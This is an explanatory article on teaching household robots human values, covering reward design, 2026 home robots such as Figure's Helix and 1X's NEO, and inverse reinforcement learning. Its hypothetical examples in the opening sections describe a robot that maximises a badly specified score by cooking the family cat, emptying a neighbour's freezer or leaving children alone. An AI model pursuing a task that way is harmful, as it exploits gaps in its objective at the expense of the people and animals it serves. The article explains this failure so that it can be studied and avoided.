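# Teaching household robots human values, and what to do when people disagree

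## What it means for a household robot to share human values

A household robot does chores in a home, such as tidying, folding, carrying, and perhaps one day cooking. It has to move well, but it also has to choose actions that the people who live there would want, in situations that nobody described to it beforehand. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers call the general problem *value alignment*, which means building a machine whose goals match what people care about closely enough that people benefit when it achieves them.

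Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, said in a 2015 interview that a domestic robot "has to share a pretty good cross-section of human values" (Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*). Otherwise, he said, it might put the cat in the oven for dinner because the fridge is empty and the kids are hungry. The robot in this example finds a way to feed the children and does so without malfunctioning, but it doesn't know that the family wouldn't want their cat cooked, which is so obvious that no parent would think to mention it to a babysitter.

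Russell also sketched a remedy called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers the goal that would explain a person's behaviour. In his example, the same robot watches its owner crawl out of bed, grind some brown round things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and end up looking happy. It should infer that coffee is part of what the person wants in the morning. Books, films and the web offer further evidence, since they record "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why".

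In an interview, Russell called differences between people's values "an intrinsic problem". He said one could argue that machines should err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict, but that this might be difficult. He also expected a "values industry" to emerge, with a strong commercial reason to get values right, because people would stop buying household robots if one or two of them cooked a cat.

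These remarks raise three separate questions. The first is whether a machine can learn human values at all. Russell was guardedly hopeful. He thought that human values might stay "somewhat mysterious" forever, but that behaviour reveals a good deal of them and a machine with the basics right should not be able to do great harm. The second question is how a machine should learn them. It could watch people, read what they write, ask them, or follow written rules, and each method can go wrong in its own way. The third is whose values it should learn. Even with a perfect method, a robot would learn that the parent wants vegetables on the table and the child does not. In a talk that Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)* describes, Russell imagined a robot that abandons its family to help impoverished people in Sudan. Some moral views would support the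 robot's priorities, but a family would be unlikely to buy it.

### Rewards, values, preferences and norms

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. Higher numbers are better, and the program tries to maximise the total over time. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the program, or the robot it runs, does in each situation. Russell's example in 2015 was DQN, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games. Its reward function was the game score, and its policy was the mapping it learned from screen to joystick.

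A *value function* gives the total future reward that the robot can expect from a situation. For a situation $s$ and a policy $\pi$,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\,\right],$$

where $r_0, r_1, r_2$ are the rewards at successive steps after $s$, the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over what might happen, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot earns 100 points when dinner reaches the table and nothing before that. A kitchen with pasta on the boil has earned no reward yet, but if the robot finishes the job nine times in ten from there, the situation is worth about 90 (with $\gamma$ close to 1). Chess programs rely on the same idea. As Russell explained, they look a dozen moves ahead and then guess how useful the resulting positions are.

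Russell used the phrase "value function" more loosely. When he said that coffee is part of "the human value function in the morning", he meant everything the person cares about, which is closer to a reward function than to the technical value function. A technical value function depends on the policy, so a kitchen full of glassware has a lower value for a clumsy robot than for a skillful one. How much the owner cares about the glasses does not depend on the robot's skill.

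The remaining terms are everyday words with narrower meanings. A *value* is a broad aim that guides a person's choices, such as safety, privacy or tradition. A *preference* is a person's ranking of particular options. A *norm* is a shared expectation in a group about how to behave in a given setting. For example, a mother who values thrift may prefer last night's rice to a takeaway, and her family may have a norm that nobody eats until everyone has sat down. People who share a value can still rank the options in opposite ways. Two parents may both value safety, but one wants the knives in a locked drawer and the other wants them on the wall where everyone can see them. A robot could therefore share a family's values in this sense and still put the knives in the wrong place.

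### Why a list of goals and penalties always omits something

The obvious way to give a robot values is to write its reward function by hand. In the empty fridge example, suppose an engineer awards the robot 100 points for feeding the children and subtracts 10 for each broken dish and 1 for each minute that passes. Walking to the shop and cooking takes 40 minutes and scores 60, but cooking the cat takes 30 minutes and scores 70, so a robot maximizing its score would cook the cat.

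The engineer forgot to list the cat, which for a robot that maximises its score has the same effect as judging the cat worthless. Anything missing from the list has a weight of zero, so the robot will sacrifice any amount of it to gain one more point.

So the engineer adds a penalty of 1,000 points for harming the cat. Now the best plan is to empty the neighbour's freezer in the shared cellar, which takes 35 minutes and scores 65. After the engineer adds a penalty for theft, the best plan is the trip to the shop that the engineer had in mind all along, but it leaves the children alone in the house for most of 40 minutes. At Northeastern, Russell made the same point about a robot whose task is to cure cancer. He could say "Cure cancer, but don't do this" for every mistake he could foresee, but nobody can foresee every solution that a more intelligent machine might find. The same problem arises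 with a kitchen robot that is no more intelligent than the engineer, because people care about more things in a home than anyone will list.

The sizes of the penalties also cause trouble. Suppose dinner is worth 100 points, and crossing the kitchen carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of treading on the cat. If an engineer sets the penalty for harming the cat at a million points, the expected penalty for crossing is 1,000 points, and the robot's best plan is to stand still while the children go hungry. If the penalty is 1,000 points, the expected penalty for crossing is one point, and the robot makes dinner. The penalty sets how much risk to the cat a hot meal can justify, rather than banning harm outright. Every pair of things that people care about needs a relative weight like this. Russell spoke of a balance between nutritional value and sentimental value, but engineers have no table of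 such weights.

A flat prohibition on putting animals in ovens would do no harm and would have saved the cat. Short lists of prohibitions are a sensible guard against disasters that people can name in advance, but they cannot be the whole of a robot's values. The case for going beyond such lists gets stronger as robots improve. Russell's worry was about systems that are extremely good at optimising a function that "isn't quite right"; a clumsy robot with the engineer's three lines would never catch the cat. He would rather have a robot that looks at the fridge and the cat, then calls the mother to ask.

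### How a home robot of 2026 decides and moves

Few companies now try to script a home robot behaviour by behaviour. Figure's *Helix*, in which the Californian humanoid maker introduced its control system, put the price of a single new behaviour under older methods at hours of expert programming or thousands of demonstrations, which is far too much for anything as varied as a home. A common design today divides the work between a planner and a controller. The planner is a *vision-language model* (VLM), a model that takes in images and text and answers in text. It decides what to do. The controller is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into movements of the arms and body. (Usage varies: Figure applies the term VLA to the whole system.)

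The planner in the first Helix, from February 2025, had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and ran seven to nine times a second, according to VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*. The controller had 80 million parameters and issued commands 200 times a second. The planner sent it the scene and the goal encoded as a string of numbers rather than as a sentence. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes another layer below the controller, which runs a thousand times a second and handles balance and contact.

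Say someone tells such a robot to clear a table that holds dirty plates, a half-finished jigsaw and a sleeping cat. The planner works out what is in the picture and puts the steps in order. The controller reaches for the plates, and the bottom layer keeps the robot upright while it leans. People care about whether the jigsaw counts as clutter, which the planner determines, and about how fast the arm swings past the cat, which the controller determines.

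Values can get into this machinery in four places:

- **Training data.** A controller that learns from recordings of people also learns their habits, such as what counts as tidy and how to fold a towel. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced recording in the buildings of the property company Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 residential units. Whoever lives in the recorded homes is, without having set out to, teaching the robot how a home should look.
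- **Reward.** Where a company uses reinforcement learning, its engineers choose what earns points. In Helix 02 the method serves the balance layer, which also learned from over 1,000 hours of human motion data, as VnExpress' *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* reports. Rewards at that level bear on staying upright. They have little to do with cats.
- **Written rules.** A planner that reads text can consult a list of principles before it acts, or a separate model can check its plans against one.
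- **Instructions.** The people in the home can simply say "leave the jigsaw".

The company controls the data and the rewards, and the household mostly controls the instructions. A planner built on a general VLM has also been trained on a great deal of human writing about pets and dinner, so the mistake of cooking the cat is probably less likely than it looked in 2015, and the jigsaw example is a better test.

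NEO, a humanoid robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is an exception to this pattern. It launched with a 160-million-parameter movement model and a built-in language model for conversation, according to DroneXL (2025). 1X has also developed a system based on a video model.

### What home robots can do so far

The most informative recent test is Figure's own, published in September 2026, of Helix 2.5, the latest version of its system. Robots did three chores in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where the company had collected no data. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, gives the counts from Figure's chart. The counts compare Helix 2.5 with an otherwise identical system that had not first learned from Index, Figure's dataset of human behaviour.

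| Chore | What counted as success | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet corners at the head, duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

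The text of Figure's report gives the baseline as 9%, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3%, but this difference hardly matters next to the size of the gain. More than 90,000 people contribute to Index each week (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*), and the comparison isolates what their recordings added.

Figure ran the test itself, but it set a strict standard. Half-finished chores earned no credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The scoring was blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). However, the robots had practised the same three chores elsewhere, with a separate set of trained weights for each, so only the homes and the objects were new. They were also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) noted that four towels took more than five minutes in Figure's video. Figure itself cautions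 that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026).

The scoring left out what matters most for the question of values. A trial succeeded if the toys reached the basket. Nobody scored whether the robot could tell a toy from a keepsake, or judge whether to leave a child's half-built tower standing. The 56% therefore measures skill at chores that people had already chosen and defined. Helix 2.5 is also unusual in how it was trained. Helix 02 started from a ready-made VLM, but the new base model, as Park explains, started from random weights and learned from Index alone. Anything it learned about how people treat their homes came from recorded activity, not from earlier training on human writing.

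Households can already order NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month. OODA Loop reports that 1X plans to deliver it by December 2026 but has not specified which functions will work without help at launch. Salvador, writing in October, found company plans but no evidence of widespread deployment. NEO is to arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Later that month, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that the robot is on sale but that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it.

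A remote operator would prevent the mistake in Russell's example, since a person looking through the robot's cameras will not cook the cat. But the operator is a stranger who can see into the kitchen, and Salvador advises buyers to find out when an operator connects and what the robot records. The Robot Report acknowledges the privacy risk but still argues that 1X should embrace the arrangement, with people far away doing the thinking for the robot. Operators may also affect how the robot behaves after they disconnect. NEO's movement model learned from remotely operated robots, and eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* describes the first customers' homes as a further source of learning. If an operator sweeps the jigsaw back into its box, the robot could learn to do the same.

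## Inferring values from what people do

A robot that learns from a recording of someone sweeping a jigsaw into its box may learn the motion without learning the reason for it. The family may have needed the table for dinner, or the person may have mistaken the puzzle for clutter. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Russell sketched as a remedy in 2015, is meant to infer the reason by reversing reinforcement learning and working from behaviour to a reward function.

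### What goes in and what comes out

An IRL method needs a description of the *states* a home can be in (beans in the tin, kettle cold, resident in bed), the *actions* open to the person in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. It also needs observations of which action the person took in which state. Finally, it needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their behaviour. Without such an assumption, seeing the resident grind coffee beans gives no evidence about what they value, since they might be acting against their own preferences.

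IRL algorithms search for a reward function that fits the recorded behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most of them as alternating between two linked steps. The program guesses a reward function, predicts how someone with that reward function would behave, compares the prediction with the record, and guesses again. The result is a reward function or, in some versions, a probability for each of many reward functions. The robot can then plan its own behaviour to score well on that result.

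### The first version and its trivial answer

Russell had published algorithms for this with the computer scientist Andrew Ng in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Their behavioural model was the simplest one available: the person always acts optimally. Let $a_1$ be the action the person takes in each state. The matrix $P_{a_1}$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under that action, $P_a$ holds the same for some other action $a$, and the vector $R$ lists the reward of every state. With $\gamma$ as the discount on later rewards and $I$ as the identity matrix, the person's choices are optimal exactly when

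$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the value function of the person's policy, written as a vector with one entry per state. The condition therefore means that no other action, in any state, would lead to a more valuable next state on average.

Suppose a resident makes coffee every morning and never tea. For this choice to be optimal, the reward for coffee only has to be at least as high as the reward for tea. Rewards of 2 for coffee and 0 for tea meet this condition, but so do rewards of 0 for both, since every choice is then equally good. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. It affects every problem of this kind because a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

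They added two tie-breakers, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out. A good reward function should make the person's action beat the next best one by a wide margin, and it should keep rewards small and mostly zero. Among the reward functions that pass the test, the program picks the one that maximises

$$\sum_{s} \min_{a \neq a_1} \big(P_{a_1}(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;-\; \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1,$$

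where $P_a(s)$ is the row of the matrix for state $s$, the last term adds up the sizes of all the rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts. A cap on each reward stops the margin from growing forever. Standard software for linear programming solves this quickly.

The tie-breakers are heuristics, though, as the coffee drinker example shows. If rewards can range from −2 to 2 and the penalty is light, giving coffee 2 and tea −2 produces the widest margin. Those rewards would imply that the resident detests tea, but a few cups of coffee are weak evidence for that. With a heavy penalty, both rewards are zero again.

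### Matching results instead of recovering the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to do without the right answer. They began from the trouble with hand-written rewards: both could drive competently, and neither believed they could write down a reward function for driving well. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. In a kitchen, the features $\phi$ might be broken dishes, minutes spent and close passes by the cat, and the weights $w$ are the prices that the engineer in the empty fridge example had to invent. The *feature expectations* of a policy $\pi$ are its discounted running totals of each feature,

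$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big],$$

and the value of the policy is simply $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the robot's totals $\mu(\pi)$ lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the person's totals $\mu_E$, then

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \epsilon$$

for any weights of length at most 1. In other words, a robot that breaks as few dishes, takes as long and keeps as far from the cat as the person does will do about as well as the person by the person's own standards, whatever those are.

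The algorithm starts with a random policy and looks for weights under which the person outscores it by the widest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and looks for new weights under which the person still outscores every policy so far. It stops when the remaining margin is smaller than $\epsilon$.

Abbeel and Ng tested this in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the program reproduced every style. In one style the driver kept returning to the road to hit cars in the right lane. In another the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored everyone else. Both demonstrations had the same collision total, 0.06, but the program gave collisions a weight of 0.108 in the first case and only 0.009 in the second, where it gave staying in the middle lane a weight of 0.81. The weights therefore distinguished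 a driver who aimed for collisions from one who was indifferent to them. The theory guarantees that the program will match the driver's performance, but not that it will find the right weights. The method also offers no protection against a bad teacher, since the program learned to hit cars as readily as to avoid them.

With this method, an engineer no longer has to set the weight on each feature, but someone still has to list the features. Abbeel and Ng proved that a small omission from the list reduces performance only slightly, but leaving out a household's cat would be a large omission.

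### Three mornings of coffee

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), objected that a typical IRL problem contains too little information to support a single answer. They kept a probability for every candidate reward function instead, and they dropped the assumption that people never slip. Their behavioural model makes the person *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that better options are more likely but never certain:

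$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*(s,b,R)}}.$$

Here $Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the total future reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. The number $\alpha$, the *inverse temperature*, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choice is random, and at a very high value the person almost never errs. Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each reward function after observations $O$ of actions $a_i$ in states $s_i$:

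$$P(R \mid O) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

Suppose a robot considers two hypotheses about a resident who has both coffee and tea in the cupboard. Under hypothesis 1, coffee is worth 2 and tea 0. Under hypothesis 2, both are worth 0, so the resident has no preference. The robot starts with equal confidence in each hypothesis and sets $\alpha$ to 1. The resident makes coffee with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) \approx 0.88$ under hypothesis 1 and 0.5 under hypothesis 2.

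| What the robot has seen | Probability of seeing it under hypothesis 1 | Under hypothesis 2 | Updated probability of hypothesis 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 0.50 |
| One coffee morning | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Two coffee mornings | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Three coffee mornings | 0.68 | 0.125 | 0.85 |
| Three coffees, then a tea | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.57 |

A single cup of tea reverses most of the increase in probability from three mornings of coffee. Assuming a more reliable resident would not help much. Someone with no preference makes coffee three times running one time in eight, so the probability after three mornings cannot exceed 0.89 at any $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is only 0.1, the same three mornings raise it to just 0.57. The calculation also includes only two explanations, and real behaviour usually has more.

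The robot can act before it is certain what the person wants. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the reward function is uncertain, the best policy is the one that does best on the average reward function. After three mornings, coffee has an average reward of about 1.7 (0.85 × 2) and tea has 0, so the robot should make coffee.

With realistic numbers of states, this method takes a lot of computation, because the program has to solve a planning problem to find $Q^*$ for each reward function it evaluates. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduced the computation by sampling possible $Q$ values and calculating the rewards from them, which is much easier than calculating $Q^*$ from rewards.

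Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, also tested the Bayesian version in person, with 54 participants who searched a simulated town for gunmen with advice from a robot. At each building, a participant could send in an armoured robot, which took about 15 seconds, or walk straight in and risk losing health. From these choices, the software estimated how much weight each participant gave to health versus time. When the software started with no information about these weights, a robot that adopted the participant's weights won more trust than one that kept its own, and the team performed equally well with either. When it started from an average of earlier participants, adopting the individual's weights brought no apparent benefit. One reading is that a decent guess about people in general is enough for a trade-off this simple,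 though a home involves many more trade-offs.

### Comparing whole plans

Matching feature totals leaves a loose end, because many different mixtures of behaviour produce the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the matter by choosing the mixture that matches the totals and otherwise commits to as little as possible. Where actions have predictable results, the probability of a whole path $\zeta$ is then

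$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $f_\zeta$ counts the features along the path, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The program adjusts each weight by the gap between the feature counts it observed and those the model predicts, until the gap closes.

This looks like the Boltzmann formula, but it applies to complete plans rather than single steps. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first turning. The step-by-step model splits the probability evenly between the shared turning and the lone route, so the lone route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The whole-path model gives each route a third. If a resident took the three routes equally often, a robot using the step-by-step model could wrongly infer that they dislike the lone one,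 because the model predicts they would take it half the time.

The team used GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 trips that the program had not seen, its predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The figure was 77.3% for the step-by-step model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gain over the step-by-step model is real but small, and taxi drivers evidently choose roads mostly for speed.

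### Copying the behaviour or learning the reward

The alternative to inferring values is *imitation*. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a neural network to choose the same action a person did in each situation, without representing the person's goals. The driving survey *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes the resulting policy as limited to the actions in the training data.

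Suppose the robot learned to make coffee in a kitchen where the machine was to the left of the sink, and then the family moves. A cloned policy has learned to reach left of the sink, but a robot that has learned that coffee is worth 2 can look for the machine and plan a new way to it. In a grid-world test, Abbeel and Ng's program needed only a few demonstrations to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than a program that copied the expert's moves needed.

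This advantage holds only if the reward refers to something that still applies in the new setting, such as a full cup in the resident's hand, rather than a gripper at certain coordinates. The robot also has to be able to operate the new machine, because a reward function specifies a goal but not how to achieve it. Copying also works better in new settings than it used to, as Helix 2.5's chores in unfamiliar homes showed. With recordings from enough kitchens, a new kitchen will resemble some of those already recorded.

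*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes between two uses of IRL. An engineer can use it to improve a robot's imitation, and if the robot performs well, it doesn't matter whether the inferred reward is what the person really wanted. But the reward itself has to be right when the purpose is to find out what a person wants. Most experiments with robots measure performance, so a high success rate in them is weak evidence that a robot has learned anybody's values.

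### Why home robots mostly imitate

Figure's Index and the remotely operated robots behind NEO's movement model both supply behaviour for robots to imitate. Companies have good reasons to choose imitation, since it turns recordings into a policy by ordinary supervised learning, without the robot having to experiment. IRL has to learn a reward and a policy together, and according to Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, it has often taken thousands of attempts at a task. Few households would accept that many attempts. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, add that classical IRL often depends on hand-picked features, strong assumptions about behaviour or a large number of demonstrations.

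There is also little to infer when a company wants a robot to fold towels, because everyone already knows the goal and the hard part is the folding. The drawback of imitation appears later, when an owner wants to inspect or change how strongly the robot avoids breaking a glass. An imitation-trained network has no single setting for this, because whatever it has learned about glasses is spread across millions of parameters.

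IRL is still used when people need the reward itself. Biologists use it to study animal behaviour, as Skalse and Abate note, and engineers use it to obtain rewards for tasks that are hard to specify by hand. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes recent extensions that learn from imperfect demonstrations or use language to choose between candidate rewards.

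### Recent work on robot arms

Han and colleagues made IRL fast enough to use on real robots. Their system, MPAIL2, learns from recordings of a task that leave out the motor commands. It infers a reward that scores the recorded scenes above the robot's own attempts. It also learns a *world model*, which predicts what an action will lead to. The robot uses the world model to plan, tries the plan, and then updates everything it has learned. Across more than 96 training runs on two kinds of robot arm, the team compared MPAIL2 with behaviour cloning, which was given the motor commands.

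| Task | MPAIL2, best saved version | MPAIL2, final version | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 100% | 62% | 94% |
| Picking up and placing an object | 82% | 68% | 12% |
| Putting a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 34% |

The pick-and-place result took under 40 minutes of training from scratch. With the same amount of training, a standard reinforcement learning method that was given rewards scored 0% on all three tasks. After about ten minutes, MPAIL2 also began to retry when it missed a grasp, though nobody had demonstrated this. When the team changed the direction of the pick-and-place task, a robot that kept its earlier learning reached 94%, one that started from scratch reached 53%, and behaviour cloning reached 18%.

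The middle column deserves attention because the researchers tested several versions and then picked the best, which an owner at home could not do. An operator also put the objects back between attempts, and a restricted workspace kept the arm safe. Most importantly, the robot learned from recordings of itself doing the task under human control. It cannot yet learn by watching a person make coffee, as in Russell's example.

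*Beyond Pixels* presents FLORA, a method that needs only five demonstrations. A language model writes a short program that scores progress on a task, and an optimiser tunes the numbers in it. The program uses the positions of objects relative to one another, so a score for opening one box can also work with a different box or camera angle. Xu and colleagues tested FLORA on eight simulated tasks and three real ones, including unscrewing a bulb, and the learned scores transferred to new positions, viewpoints and objects without retraining. But FLORA takes the goal as given. It adds its scores in a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, which prevents the robot from gaming them but also means it can't learn anything new from them about what people want.

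*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) removes the compute-heavy back-and-forth between reward and policy. Its rewards gave the best or nearly the best results in most of its tests, which included a simulated kitchen. *GIFT* (2026) instead uses a language model to put the demonstrator's intent into words. From demonstrations on a real arm, it correctly identified modelling clay as something the person would want packed, because it is an art supply, and an expensive phone as something to store. The clay's visible features alone would not have shown this. Inferring intent this way is closer to Russell's idea than achieving a higher success rate is, although the results also reflect the language model's assumptions about what people usually intend.

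All of these demonstrations came from researchers or simulations. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, a protocol with no results yet, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) plan to have people who care for older adults teach a pair of robot arms. The teaching will take place over up to three visits to a real house at Georgia Tech and end with tasks the carers choose. The robot will learn movements rather than rewards, but the team still decided against behaviour cloning, which often generalises poorly, and vision-language-action models, which may need slow retraining to suit one person's preferences.

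## Why behaviour alone does not settle what people value

In a real home, far more than two reward functions would fit what the robot observes over three mornings of coffee, and its model of the resident's behaviour will be wrong in some way. Watching for longer does not solve either problem, because a robot could predict everything the resident does and still be wrong about the reasons.

### Different rewards, same coffee

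A reward function is *partially identifiable* when even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour leaves several candidates. Some of this ambiguity is trivial, since doubling every reward changes nobody's choices. *Potential shaping* is less trivial. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ into

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

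A person gains the potential of each state on the way in and pays it back on the way out. Over a whole course of action that starts in $s_0$, the additions cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The remainder depends on where the person starts, not on what they do. Every plan therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best plan stays the best.

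Suppose a resident can make instant coffee, worth 8, right away, or spend one step grinding beans and then drink a fresh cup. This example adapts a three-state one in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

| Resident | Reward for grinding | Reward for the fresh cup | Total at γ = 0.9 | Total at γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
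| Likes the drink | 0 | 10 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Likes the grinding | 9 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Hates grinding, adores the drink | −90 | 110 | 9.0 | 7.9 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, all three residents grind beans every morning. If they are Boltzmann-rational, they also lapse and make instant coffee equally often. Ng and Russell's preference for small, mostly zero rewards would rule out the last row, but it would narrowly favour the grinding enthusiast over the coffee drinker.

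Shifting reward between the possible results of an action also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by some combination of this redistribution, potential shaping and scaling.

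How much ambiguity is left depends on the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate showed that if people are Boltzmann-rational, perfect data determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. The same holds for a later form of Ziebart's maximum entropy model, in which people maximise reward while keeping their choices as varied as possible. In both cases, the inferred reward ranks every policy as the true one does, so the ambiguity is harmless in the home where the robot learned. If people always choose perfectly, the data identifies only the best policies and generally leaves the ranking of the rest open. Mistakes help show how people rank the options they usually reject. For example, if a coffee drinker sometimes makes tea but almost never drinks water, this suggests that they prefer tea to water. A robot couldn't infer this if they always made coffee.

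### What goes wrong when the robot moves

A robot that picked the wrong row of the table would behave perfectly until something about the environment changed. In the last column, the discount drops from 0.9 to 0.89, and the third resident's rewards now favour instant coffee while the other two still favour grinding.

A change in how actions turn out has the same effect. Skalse and Abate imagine a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right lands straight right, up and to the right, or down and to the right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for landing straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. The signs are reversed for steps to the left. On the slippery floor, behaviour could not distinguish the two functions. On a dry floor, where every step lands as intended, the first sends the robot right and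 the second sends it left.

Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. They proved that reward functions that fit the same behaviour can differ by 1 in a new environment, even if only the outcome of one action in one state has changed. This is a worst case, so it rules out a guarantee that what a robot learns from behaviour will carry over to a new environment, but it doesn't show that a typical robot will fail. If a robot learns in a showroom kitchen and works in somebody else's, its designers still need a reason beyond the fit to behaviour to trust what it learned.

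### The resident who hates coffee

All of this assumed a correct behavioural model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a robot could infer if it also had to learn that model. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ paired with a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The robot sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

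Take a resident who prefers coffee to tea and always picks the better drink. Now take one with the opposite reward function, $-R$, who hates coffee and always picks the worst drink available. Both make coffee every morning. If $-p$ is the planner that reverses every reward before acting on it, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

and the two residents behave alike in every situation. A third resident has no preferences at all and makes coffee by reflex. In fact any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour regardless.

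The proof takes one line, but the result is serious for a robot that rules out none of the reward functions that fit the evidence. Whatever policy the robot follows, at least one of those functions makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that Occam's razor, the rule that favours simpler explanations, does not justify dismissing the perverse resident. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The program for the perverse resident is the program for the sensible one plus two minus signs, so the lengths are nearly equal. The reflex explanation is among the shortest, since it contains little beyond the behaviour itself. Another of the shortest explanations is that the resident earns a reward of 1 for whatever they do, and is therefore always perfectly rational.

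The right explanation is probably much longer, because it would have to include every human bias and its strength. For example, irrelevant digits from a social security number can change what people will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the case is not proven, and comparing lengths assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. But the two minus signs are enough to show that simplicity alone won't find the right pair.

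### The running shoes

The problem also arises in more ordinary situations at home. Suppose a resident buys running shoes in January and still has not run by June. She may value fitness but keep failing to act on it, in which case a helpful robot would put the shoes by the bed and open the curtains at six. She may value her sleep and have bought the shoes in a weak moment, in which case the robot should leave the curtains alone and offer to sell the shoes. Or she may just like how they look. All three explanations predict that she would buy the shoes and not run.

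If a woman buys running gear and plans to run in the mornings, but stays in bed, her behaviour doesn't settle whether she values running. Calling the mornings in bed a mistake assumes that she does, while calling the purchase a mistake assumes that she doesn't. A psychologist could measure how strongly she favours the present over the future, but that would not establish whether the plan or the lie-in reflects what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the difficulty to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish, without further assumptions, how they ought to be.

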